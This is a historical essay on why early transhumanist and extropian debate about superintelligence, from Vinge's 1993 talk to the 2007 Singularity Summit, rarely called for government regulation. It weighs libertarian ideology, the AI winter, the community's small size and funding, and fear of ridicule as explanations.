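# Why government action was absent from early superintelligence discussion

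## What the early discussion said about government

Superintelligence is an intellect far above the human level in practically every field. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers had speculated about it since at least the 1960s. Sustained debate over how to build one and how to survive it began in the 1990s among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. From about 1993 to 2006 they argued with programmers, economists and a few critics, mostly on email lists. Many participants expected superintelligence within decades, and several warned that it could end the human species, but almost none asked a government to act.

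Governments could have acted on such a danger through laws, licences, inspections, treaties, state-run projects or funding for work on the risk. They already applied most of these to nuclear technology, so the participants had an existing model to draw on.

### People and texts

The founding text of the discussion is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a talk that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium whose sponsors included a NASA research centre. Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and human models of the future stop working. He listed four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in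 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

People continued to disagree about how fast the change would happen. In a hard takeoff, machines go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability too fast for institutions to react. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. People who expected a hard takeoff usually had in mind a seed AI, which could redesign itself to become more intelligent. Vinge thought a very fast transition likely, but he told his critics in 1998 that a slow one would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

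The most attentive readers of Vinge's idea were the extropians, the first organised transhumanists, who gathered around the philosopher Max More, his Extropy Institute and its mailing list. In *The Principles of Extropy*, José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the institute, dates the formal start of the philosophy to 1988. The group had a written creed, *The Extropian Principles*. The version that circulated on the list in 1996 included "Spontaneous Order", by which members meant support for decentralised and voluntary ways of coordinating society.

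Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the more vocal members of that list, wanted to bring about the Singularity. In July 2000 he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around 2000 he wrote a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, and in 2001 a technical treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*. "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI whose designers have made it benevolent and made sure it will stay that way. His circle debated these ideas on its own mailing list, SL4.

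The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who moved to Oxford, was a more academic figure at the centre of the same community. He studied what he called existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential, and he counted badly programmed superintelligence among them. The circles overlapped heavily. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for Bostrom's volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* and asked for corrections to the drafts in June 2006. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who persistently advocated regulating AI, sent his reply, *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), to SL4, the extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and a list for AI researchers all at once. Anyone in this community who wanted to argue for government action knew where to reach the others.

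### Silence, dismissal and suspicion

People discussing a problem may never mention government. They may also mention it freely but leave it out of their proposals, either because they think state action would be futile or because they see the state as an obstacle.

In 1998, More himself argued that a superintelligence could not transform the world alone, because it would have to work with "humans, corporations, and other machines". His list omits governments, even though he expected a gradual process that would leave legislatures plenty of time to act.

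Vinge's 1993 talk is the clearest example of someone dismissing government action. He considered outlawing the technology, but said in a sentence or two that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Bostrom's talk at the first Singularity Summit, in 2006, is an example of suspicion of the state. According to the transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he said humanity could permanently lose its future through a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress or through a repressive totalitarian regime. He added that he was not arguing for or against international governance, and that things on his list could also have good effects.

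Dismissal and suspicion of government are both common in the record. On the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He wrote that no proponent of AI regulation had yet met the challenge. Hibbard (2003) quoted the exchange back to the list in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky had not overlooked the subject, since he had already put the same question to other opponents. Much of what needs explaining is therefore why people who had thought about government action rejected it.

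### The 1998 comments on Vinge

The absence of government is easiest to study where many people wrote on the same subject at the same time, as they did in a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he thought conversation about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in at most 1,500 words each. The invitees included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Thirteen people responded, including Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge answered them one by one, and in September 1998 the debate moved to the extropians' mailing list for two weeks.

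None of the thirteen proposed any state action on superintelligence, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky held that every technological species reaches a Singularity unless it destroys itself first, and that a seed AI might complete the last stage in a fraction of a second. He thought that deliberately trying to delay the Singularity would only raise the odds of extinction. Hanson replied from economics that smarter engineers had never yet produced runaway growth, because their problems got harder as the engineers got smarter. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, so a serious mistake by them could be permanent, but he did not ask whether anyone outside the project should be able to check their work.

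A few contributors came close to discussing government. The novelist David Brin praised the mutual accountability that open information makes possible, and warned that extreme suspicion of authority could tear Western civilisation apart. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, observed that the United States could not enforce worldwide control over the development of nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers later managed to discourage their spread. An arms-control advocate could have built a proposal on that last point, but Sandberg used the case to argue that no single technology was likely to give its first owner unlimited power over everyone. Alexander Chislenko, another extropian, proposed a programme for reaching a good future, which consisted of research on contracts, software agents and secure communication. He hoped for a world that would look like a free market of minds, without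 coercion.

In his replies, Vinge discussed states directly, as rivals. He imagined two nations with military programmes for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win outright. As each spied on the other, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very large risks, and he thought humanity might not survive. Vinge called this a "grim little story" and went on to the next commenter without suggesting a treaty or any other way for the two governments to stop.

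The collection is weak evidence that the thirteen opposed state action, because Hanson had asked for criticism of a concept, and a contributor who stuck to the question had no particular reason to discuss legislation. It is better evidence about their habits of thought, since several of them did go on to discuss what people ought to do, and they suggested research, open information and better design.

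### Hibbard's complaint of 2006

By 2006 the discussion had a public conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page credits the institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with founding it. The first summit was free and took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It filled more than 1,800 seats and had another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*.

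The organisers had announced the programme a month earlier in a press release, which Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). It gave nine of the speakers a question each. Kurzweil was to discuss whether takeoff would be soft or hard and how humans would "stay in control". Christine Peterson, a nanotechnology advocate, was to discuss how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through the Singularity, and Yudkowsky was to discuss how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity. None of the nine questions mentioned laws, regulators or governments, though regulation would have been a natural part of an answer to any of these three.

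Three days before the Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wrote that he wanted someone at the Summit to make the case, and was not himself trying to convince anyone that such regulation was needed. He had in mind rules backed by a broad public movement, like those for environmental and consumer protection, and treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

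Hibbard then went through the speakers. He was puzzled that they did not include James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, because Hughes was the obvious person to argue for regulating AI. Bostrom might do so, since he took existential threats seriously and had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but Hibbard knew of nothing by him in favour of regulating AI. Kurzweil also supported regulating those two technologies, but he was pessimistic about AI because he thought a greater intelligence would always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Yudkowsky was clear about the danger and, in Hibbard's words, "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation". Hibbard believed that Yudkowsky's institute meant to build the first AI itself and have it take over the world before governments could react, a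 scenario he considered very unlikely.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben, by contrast, wanted a total ban on all the radical new technologies, by Hibbard's account. Hibbard thought such a ban would be both shameful and politically impossible. He had read the remaining speakers' statements on the Summit's website and found no sign that any of them would advocate regulation. As Hibbard saw it, the programme therefore included a speaker who wanted the technology stopped and several who wanted it built, but nobody who would argue that states should permit it under rules.

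"Contempt" is Hibbard's word, and he was a campaigner describing his opponents. Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge reads more like a demand for specifics than contempt. Hibbard's message is valuable mainly because he wrote it at the time, with the speakers' statements in front of him, and because parts of it can be checked. He had hoped that Bostrom would take up regulation, but Bostrom did not. Bostrom told the audience that "we don't really know" what should be done about existential risks, and that ideas that seem good can increase the danger. He suggested more research, including on Friendly AI, and new communities of scholars and policy makers. His examples of concrete protective work included disease surveillance and asteroid tracking, but he mentioned no law or treaty on AI.

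Hughes (2006) replied within the hour, under *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, and strongly agreed that the regulatory approach had received too little attention in discussion of superintelligence. Although he was the circle's best-known supporter of regulation, he recommended it partly to prevent harsher government action. He wanted transhumanists to anticipate calls for complete prohibition and to propose moderate rules against hostile or runaway AI, partly so that "we are allowed to proceed with technological progress".

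Later that day Hibbard put his complaint to Yudkowsky as a question for the Summit. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce a safe design for AI except through government action, if the institute did not intend to build AI first and have it take over before governments could respond. The question was fair, since a design for safe AI does not protect anyone from a rival who ignores it.

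Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, made the case for regulation at the next Summit, in September 2007. He proposed licences for minds with capacities as dangerous as weapons or motor vehicles, suggested that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level, and raised the possibility of banning some technology outright. He opened by saying that his background was in politics and public policy, and that he had just heard some of the audience hated that kind of thing. His invitation is evidence that the Singularity Institute was not deliberately excluding such views, though his remark suggests that some of the audience did not welcome them.

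### Five explanations

Few people asked for government action, possibly because many extropians were libertarians. Another possible reason is that governments had no interest in the subject and the community was too small to change that. Some people believed that no law could work, and some expected a takeoff too fast for governments to respond. Others planned to build a safe machine first, which would leave governments with nothing to decide.

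One person could hold several of these views at once, as Yudkowsky did by Hibbard's account, so quotations supporting each one will not settle much. It is better to test what each explanation predicts. If libertarian politics was the cause, transhumanists on the left should have been readier to ask for rules, and Hughes, who in 2007 counted himself among the "lefty transhumanists", fits that prediction. If the expected speed of takeoff was the cause, people who expected slow change should have turned to government more often, but More and Hanson both doubted a sudden takeoff in 1998 and neither turned to government.

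## Explanation: libertarian politics

Most extropians were libertarians, and their written doctrine ranked markets and voluntary agreements above the state. People with those politics would be unlikely to respond to a new danger by asking for a law. This is the simplest explanation for why the early discussion left out government action, and much of the evidence for it comes from the extropians' own documents.

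### Spontaneous order

A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning it, as prices do in a market. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) traced the extropians' belief in such orders to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. Max More made spontaneous order the fifth of five principles in the 1996 version of *The Extropian Principles*, and listed evolution, ecosystems and the brain as further examples. He wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent agents would share power and the market would coordinate their plans.

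The first ten books on the reading list More attached included Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and *The Machinery of Freedom*, in which David Friedman argues that private firms could supply law and policing without a state. Vernor Vinge's story "The Ungoverned" appeared further down the list. According to Hughes, the group's magazine, *Extropy*, had listed libertarian politics among its topics since its first issue in 1988. In 1991 the magazine ran an essay on "Privately Produced Law".

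Under this doctrine, a risk was primarily the concern of the person who took it. More wrote that extropians wanted to weigh risks and benefits for themselves and accept the outcome, and that they would "vigorously resist" anyone who used the state to impose a judgement about safety. For shared problems such as scarcity or pollution, he relied on prices and property. He told The Observer (1995) that his answer to environmental worries was to privatise the air. Supporters of such proposals usually argue that owners have an interest in keeping their property clean and can charge people who dirty it. More also told the newspaper that environmental activists often exaggerated visions of doom on purpose, and in the *Principles* he accused some of them of hallucinating catastrophe.

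Superintelligence fits this scheme badly. A flawed one could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, leaving nobody to sue its maker or buy from a safer competitor. More wrote that extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he did not say who would restrain a careless developer.

### More's reply to Joy

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for the relinquishment of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, meaning a deliberate choice not to develop them. Max More, the leading extropian, replied a month later in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). His reply explicitly discussed "runaway" superintelligent AI, so it shows how he applied his politics to the subject.

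Max More argued first that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both great benefits and military advantage. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on AI. If only responsible developers held back, the technology would pass to people with "hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up their own research to defend themselves.

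His second argument was ethical. Billions of people were suffering from disease and ageing, and he thought it indefensible to hold back technologies that might cure them. He added that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and progress. This view is not specifically libertarian, since a socialist with the same faith in progress could agree with it.

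Max More recommended that whoever was willing should take preventive measures against rogue AI, and that people and machines should integrate rapidly. He based the idea of integration on business strategy. Cisco and Microsoft, he wrote, absorbed disruptive inventions instead of trying to suppress them. He argued that humanity should do the same by building AI into its organisations and eventually into human bodies, so that people and machines would never become rivals. His plan relied entirely on companies and individuals to reduce the danger and gave public bodies no role.

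More was plainly hostile to coercion. He named state control of science and book burning as ways past rulers had limited knowledge, and he thought enforcement would turn Joy's idea from a fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". But he left the argument about authoritarian control for a separate response and rested his case on his other two arguments. He also praised the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, for planning against the technology's dangers through policy as well as engineering. He was answering a proposal for a worldwide halt, so his reply is weaker evidence of how he would have responded to licensing or inspections.

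More's politics probably influenced the standard of proof he used. He rejected relinquishment because some developers would ignore it. He still recommended safe design, ethical guidelines and oversight, though he admitted that they too could operate "only piecemeal, not universally". A law that bound most developers would have had the same defect and might have been just as useful, but he did not consider one.

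### Hughes's essay and the replies

On 6 January 2002 Hughes invited the extropian list to read a draft of his essay, first prepared for an academic conference the previous November. He argued that transhumanism had grown out of white, male, affluent American internet culture and had generally adopted a militant form of that culture's libertarianism. Extropians sometimes discussed catastrophes, he wrote, but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or as acceptable given the enormous rewards. He thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, since each person could prepare for it alone by staying at the cutting edge of technology.

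As an illustration, Hughes quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, a member of the Extropy Institute's board, who had said that it "doesn't matter what people do" because machines would leave them behind. Moravec's remark is a poor example of libertarianism, since it implies that private action is as pointless as government action.

Several of the people Hughes had described answered within hours. More (2002) called the essay slanted. Vita-More (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, listed the varied politics of the movement's founders. She had been a Green and a Democrat, and More, her husband, had been involved with Friends of the Earth and the peace movement as well as with libertarianism. Hughes added in a footnote to the revised essay that Vita-More had won a local office in Los Angeles as a Green in 1992 but resigned halfway through the term because she found the party too far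 left.

Yudkowsky (2002) objected on behalf of the people working towards the Singularity. He wrote that they were a separate group within transhumanism and included progressives such as the writer Damien Broderick and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He denied that belief in the Singularity made people complacent, saying that he had been perhaps the most worried participant in an earlier debate on the list about runaway nanotechnology. He answered Hughes's claim about collective action by pointing to the work of the Singularity Institute.

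Yudkowsky was right that his circle acted collectively, but it did so through a private nonprofit, the kind of voluntary cooperation that extropians recommended. Hughes overstated his case, though he may still have been right that libertarian habits influenced what the circle thought of doing.

### How many were libertarians

Members of the list also argued over whether extropians had to be libertarians. One member had summed up extropianism as libertarianism plus the idea that technology can alter the human condition, and More had emphatically rejected that summary. Chris Hibbert (2002) objected that nearly all the extropian principles fell under either technology or libertarianism, the exception being "Dynamic Optimism". On 21 January, More (2002) replied that libertarian views fitted the principles "extremely well", but that the principles did not require them and excluded only "highly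 statist" views.

More is the strongest source for the claim that many members did not accept the libertarian label, though he made it cautiously. Hughes had written that, according to some of the responses he received, the vocal libertarians were by then a minority on the list. More (2002) replied on 7 January that he did not know the proportions. He had noticed a growing number of less committed views, including his own, that might often sound libertarian but were more pragmatic and results-oriented.

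A poll of the list's participants in February and March 2002 suggested that libertarians were not a minority. Hughes reported in his revised essay that 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, 18% were on the American liberal left, 5% were conservatives or moderates and 7% were apolitical. He described another 15% as holding alternative views, mostly in favour of a minimal state. These are apparently the people his footnote lists as "Other", since the figures add up to about 100% only if the two groups are the same. Participants were also asked when the next event that would radically reshape humanity's future would come. The average answer was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

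The World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom had organised in 1997 as a broader alternative to the extropians, had a smaller share of libertarians. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, reported that 11% of members called themselves libertarians in a 2003 poll and 10% in a 2005 poll. Adding the European liberals, anarcho-capitalists and followers of Rand, whom he grouped with them, raises the totals to 22% and 21%, before counting believers in a minimal state. The questions differed from those in the extropian poll, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Many people interested in using technology to transform humanity were not libertarians.

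Earlier transhumanists had often been socialists. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) describes how the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal set out many of the movement's ambitions in Britain in the 1920s. Haldane expected a powerful international body, such as the League of Nations, to coordinate the improvement of the species. Bernal hoped for scientific planning, preferably under Soviet-style central command. Their successor Julian Huxley became the first head of UNESCO. None of them faced the problem of superintelligence, and they wrote when many scientists had faith in planning. Still, they shared the extropians' large hopes for technology and turned readily to public institutions, which suggests that the extropians' distrust of the state came from their politics rather than their transhumanism.

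However, Bell and Taillandier also find that most transhumanists, whatever their politics, thought re-engineering human nature mattered more than designing better institutions. That could explain some neglect of government even among people who had nothing against it.

### No right to interfere, or no ability

Someone may oppose state action because they believe the state has no right to interfere, or because they believe its interference would fail. Libertarians often hold both beliefs, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters here because only the first belief is distinctively libertarian. A person of any politics may conclude that a particular law would not work.

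More stated both objections in *The Extropian Principles*. He called coercion "unacceptable" even when meant for everyone's good, which is an objection from rights. He also wrote that no group of experts could understand and control an economy and society, and that market prices carried more information than any organisation could gather. This is Hayek's argument that central planners are not competent to do what they attempt.

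*Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), a message of 9 January, made the clearest argument from rights in that month's exchange. It argued that libertarians and social democrats must disagree about whether government may decide which enhancements people can use. Libertarians think that individuals may do as they wish so long as they harm nobody else. The World Transhumanist Association claimed to be politically neutral, but its declaration asserted a moral right to extend one's own mental and physical capacities. The message concluded that the association had adopted the libertarian position on the one question that counted, without admitting it.

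This argument concerns people who alter their own bodies and minds. It does not apply to someone who builds a superintelligence, because the libertarian principle makes an exception for harm to others, and that exception covers a machine that might kill everyone. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the law could not rely on making people pay for harm after they cause it, which a libertarian might prefer to making them ask for permission beforehand. Libertarians who took the danger seriously could therefore have supported a law against reckless AI projects without giving up their principles.

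The writers who discussed superintelligence itself mostly argued that prevention would fail, rather than that governments had no right to attempt it. This was Vinge's reason for dismissing a ban and More's main argument against Joy. In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to propose a rule that could work, which would have made little sense if he had thought that governments had no right to make one. Bostrom had a different concern, that a powerful world government might be repressive.

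Vinge and More's argument that government action would be futile also differed from Hayek's. Hayek argued that planners fail because they cannot know enough to run an economy. An official trying to stop one kind of project would need to know much less, only what such a project looks like and where to find it. Vinge and More doubted that any authority could reach everyone who might build the machine, and people who had never read Hayek could share that doubt.

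A change in the extropian creed gives some further evidence. In 1998, while drafting version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More told the list in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0* that he had dropped "Spontaneous Orders" and "any talk of markets as fundamental". That October, More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that a principle called "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Orders". The new version kept the condemnation of coercion and the passage about experts, but it treated law and government as means to happiness and progress and favoured whichever laws best served an open society. Under this milder creed, an extropian could have supported a law on AI that seemed likely to work, but in 2000 More saw no such law.

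Ideology may still have contributed to the outcome. People who dislike the state are likely to find arguments for its incompetence persuasive and to look less hard for exceptions. Max More cited nuclear weapons as a plain failure of control and passed over the partial success that Sandberg had noted in 1998. Hughes observed that most extropians remained staunch libertarians after the revision, and that More's new list of recommended books on economics and society still leaned towards anarcho-capitalism. The strongest case for the ideological explanation is therefore indirect. The extropians could ask for a law against dangerous AI and remain libertarians, but their politics made them quick to believe that every such law would fail.

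### Where superintelligence falls among transhumanist futures

The extropians' doctrine may also have influenced thinking about superintelligence less than it influenced other transhumanist projects. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writings on cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence from the 1960s onwards. She distinguishes three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and connects them with three liberal ideas about what drives history.

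In the Promethean future, individuals have unlimited liberty and use technology to remake themselves. The spontaneous future depends on the market's ability to organize scattered knowledge. The scalar future comes from rationally adding up individual interests over the long term. Taillandier names the three technologies in the same order as the three futures, which suggests that cryonics belongs with the Promethean future, nanotechnology with the spontaneous one and superintelligence with the scalar one.

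If that reading is right, the people who thought hardest about superintelligence reasoned in a way that does not favour markets in principle. Someone who adds up everyone's interests over the long term will want a government to act whenever its action would improve the total, and can oppose regulation only on the ground that it would be useless or harmful. This fits the arguments that Vinge and Yudkowsky gave, as well as Bostrom's concern with humanity's long-term potential.

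These futures overlapped in practice, because the same people often discussed all three technologies on the same lists. In his reply to Joy, More applied the language of individual self-transformation and market absorption to superintelligence. Taillandier describes the three ideas of agency as only partly conflicting, so a single writer could draw on more than one.

### Predictions

This explanation predicts that non-libertarians in the circle would have been readier to ask for regulation, and the World Transhumanist Association is a partial test of that. Its founding documents of 1999 were less libertarian than the extropian creed. According to Hughes, they accepted a responsibility to craft public policy against technological catastrophe, whereas the extropians looked only to markets. The documents also argued that peace and international cooperation would make dangerous uses of technology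 less likely. But the declaration among them said that openness to new technology works better than prohibition, and it did not call for any rule on superintelligence.

Broderick is a similar case. In *The Spike*, a book about the Singularity, he proposed a guaranteed income for everyone because he expected automation and nanotechnology to destroy a great many jobs. As Hughes describes it, the proposal was about unemployment, not the danger of the machines. Both examples partly fit the prediction. People further to the left were more willing to give government a task, but the task was not to control superintelligence. Hughes, who called for "publicly accountable state regulation" of transhuman technologies in 2002, and the few other advocates of regulation are a better test.

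The explanation also implies that people who later came to support regulation should have changed their politics first. People who thought the state had no right to interfere would have had to abandon or narrow that principle before asking for a law, but those who objected because they expected the state to fail would have needed only a reason to believe that a particular rule could succeed. If a former extropian asked governments to limit AI but still opposed the regulation of medicines and housing, that would be evidence that the earlier objection had been about the state's competence.

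## Explanation: an uninterested state and a small community

Anyone who wanted a law on superintelligence in the 1990s needed an official willing to listen and an organisation able to reach one, and it is possible that neither existed. If so, the participants' politics hardly mattered, because a group of convinced social democrats would have brought about no more government action than the extropians did.

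### The AI winter

The early discussion began at a bad time to interest a government in thinking machines. In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for processing knowledge by the 1990s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Program a year later, partly in response to the Japanese competition, according to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned online history. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of US public spending on computing, reports that DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and set three practical goals: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and an aircraft battle management system for the Navy. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

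The results disappointed nearly everyone. Contractors struggled to meet the programme's milestones. Many companies had bought expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and some found that a small change in working practice made the systems useless. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programming, collapsed once cheaper workstations could do the same work.

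A sceptical DARPA review followed in 1987. KubeDojo reports that the agency cut its funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1989–90. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the slump to 1987–93 and records that Strategic Computing cancelled new AI spending in 1988. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992. According to the security magazine War on the Rocks, DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the American programme by the time it collapsed.

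Vinge gave his talk on the Singularity in March 1993, at the end of this slump, which was AI's second. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning survey of AI for a British research council, and DARPA afterwards moved money from robotics to work with a direct military use. An official who remembered both episodes had good reason to discount a forecast of superhuman machines within thirty years.

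### What governments went on funding

Governments had not given up on AI. The expert-system budget that DARPA cut was a tiny part of federal AI spending, and the agency kept funding other AI work throughout the 1990s. The National Research Council found that DARPA's programme for intelligent systems and software received roughly $60 million in 1995. The budget that included basic research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. But DARPA was still funding speech recognition late in the decade, and it supplied devices for use in Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian. NASA had sponsored some of the research behind the assistant in Microsoft Office 97.

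Governments therefore had AI budgets and staff who understood the subject, but no interest in machines smarter than people. Their programmes paid for particular abilities, such as speech recognition and scheduling, and the Council measured the returns in products, trained researchers and military applications. The Council noted that no existing system had shown general human intelligence. A programme manager who wanted a better translation device had no reason to ask what would happen if a machine were smarter than its owners.

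There was also little for a regulator to regulate. Most of AI's commercial successes were invisible because companies had built them into larger software. US patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, but the leading holders were computer and electronics makers such as IBM, Hitachi and Motorola. Expert systems accounted for about 70% of the commercial AI market, and their North American sales were roughly $250 million. In 1997 the industry's products were things such as dictation software and programs that configured computers. A law on superintelligence would have had to define something that nobody sold or knew how to make. Even Hibbard thought in 2003 that it was too early to regulate AI.

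However, legislators sometimes take up technologies that barely exist. Hughes wrote in 2002 about bills to ban cloning and about President Bush's new bioethics council, whose chairman firmly opposed such technologies. Congress also took up nanotechnology, with a House hearing and a statute in 2003. The lack of a product made superintelligence a hard subject for politicians, but not an impossible one. Politicians could not ignore cloning's organised opponents, whereas interest in superintelligence was confined to a few mailing lists.

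### Members, money and staff

More (2001) recalled in *Re-crafting the extropian image* that he and his co-founder had started the Extropy Institute with "practically zero money". They had photocopied 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* and given them to anyone who would take one. More contrasted the institute with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose first directors were very wealthy. The foundation campaigns for civil liberties online, so it is a fair example of what people from the computer world could do in politics when they had money.

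Membership fees brought the Extropy Institute little money. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) gave the annual fee for Americans as $30, so even a thousand members would have paid only $30,000 a year. The magazine was then about to move from print to the web. Four years later, More wrote that paid membership had peaked while the magazine was coming out and had not returned to that level, despite an "enormous expansion" in awareness of the ideas.

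The mailing lists reached more people. According to Hughes, the main extropian list and its regional and topical offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers since 1991. Activity varied widely. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded figures showing that 21 people posted 24 messages in late May and early June of that year. One folder of the list's archive, *Extropians*, apparently for August 2000, contains 1,633 messages.

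Message counts measure conversation, which was most of what the extropians did together. Hughes observed that most of them had never met another extropian. More than half of the respondents to the list's 2002 poll were under 30. A few thousand scattered young people can influence a legislature by all writing to it about the same bill, but only if somebody organises them, and few of the extropians can have had contacts in government.

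Yudkowsky did not try to recruit many people. When he set up a list for people working towards the Singularity, he explained in *LIST* (1999) that he would approve each subscription himself. Applicants he did not know could send their intended first post or a reason why he "should be begging" them to join. Although this was a sensible way to get good technical discussion, it was a poor way to build a constituency.

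A handful of people funded the Singularity Institute. In November 2002 Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had been paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship, announced that they could no longer afford to. The fellowship was worth $24,000 a year, and the couple had also given Yudkowsky free housing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, estimated that replacing both would take about $32,000. An earlier donor had provided enough for four months. If nobody else contributed, Yudkowsky planned to live on savings and then look for a job that left some energy for the Singularity.

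The institute's position had improved only slightly by May 2004. Tyler Emerson, its new executive director, was its second full-time employee. In the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced a campaign to raise $10,000, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary." He thanked nine volunteers by name and listed every donor for March and April. Their gifts came to about $9,000, including $7,000 from one man. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, reported that the institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004.

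A lobbying effort needs at least one person who knows how a legislature works, spends most of the week there and can continue for several years. In late 2002 the institute could not promise its only researcher six months' pay. It had also been a tax-exempt public charity since 2001, and American law allows such charities to lobby only as a minor part of their work. The institute could publish research on policy and argue for it in general terms, but it would have needed a separate organisation for a serious campaign in Congress.

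### Fear of ridicule

Besides lacking money, the community had a partly deserved reputation for eccentricity. When The Observer put the extropians on its cover in 1995, the article called them a "science faction" and dwelt on their plans to freeze their brains and build a floating country out of old oil tankers. A civil servant who had read the article would have hesitated to invite them to a meeting.

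Members knew about the problem. Hughes warned that the extropians' stigma as an "elitist, kooky cult" could make it hard to win the support of biotechnology and computer companies. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that the big private foundations were run by committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He asked readers to suggest small foundations instead, where one or two founders could decide on their own. If foundation staff were that cautious, elected politicians were likely to be even more cautious, since their opponents would quote them.

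Yudkowsky had also devised a scale of "shock levels" for ideas about the future, which gave the SL4 list its name. *SIAI* quotes him as saying that people are generally enthusiastic about ideas one level beyond what they are used to, but that ideas two levels beyond may provoke disbelief, and a gap of four levels "can get you burned at the stake". On this theory, a frank briefing about superintelligence would probably have done more harm than good, and an advocate would have had to start with milder ideas and work up.

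Fear of ridicule is a good explanation for the silence of officials, foundations and perhaps university researchers, but a much weaker one for the silence of the extropians. Max More had changed his surname to advertise his philosophy, and he and others had publicly defended cryonics for years, so they are unlikely to have kept quiet about a licensing scheme because it might sound silly.

### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

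Some later readers attribute the absence to a different social cause, a rule against talking about politics at all. They usually trace this rule to Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", published in February 2007 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about rational thinking. Yudkowsky argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers in a battle. They feel obliged to support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, so they stop asking whether any of them is true. He therefore advised writers who want to teach a point about logic not to illustrate it with a current party dispute, because half the readers will get angry and miss the lesson.

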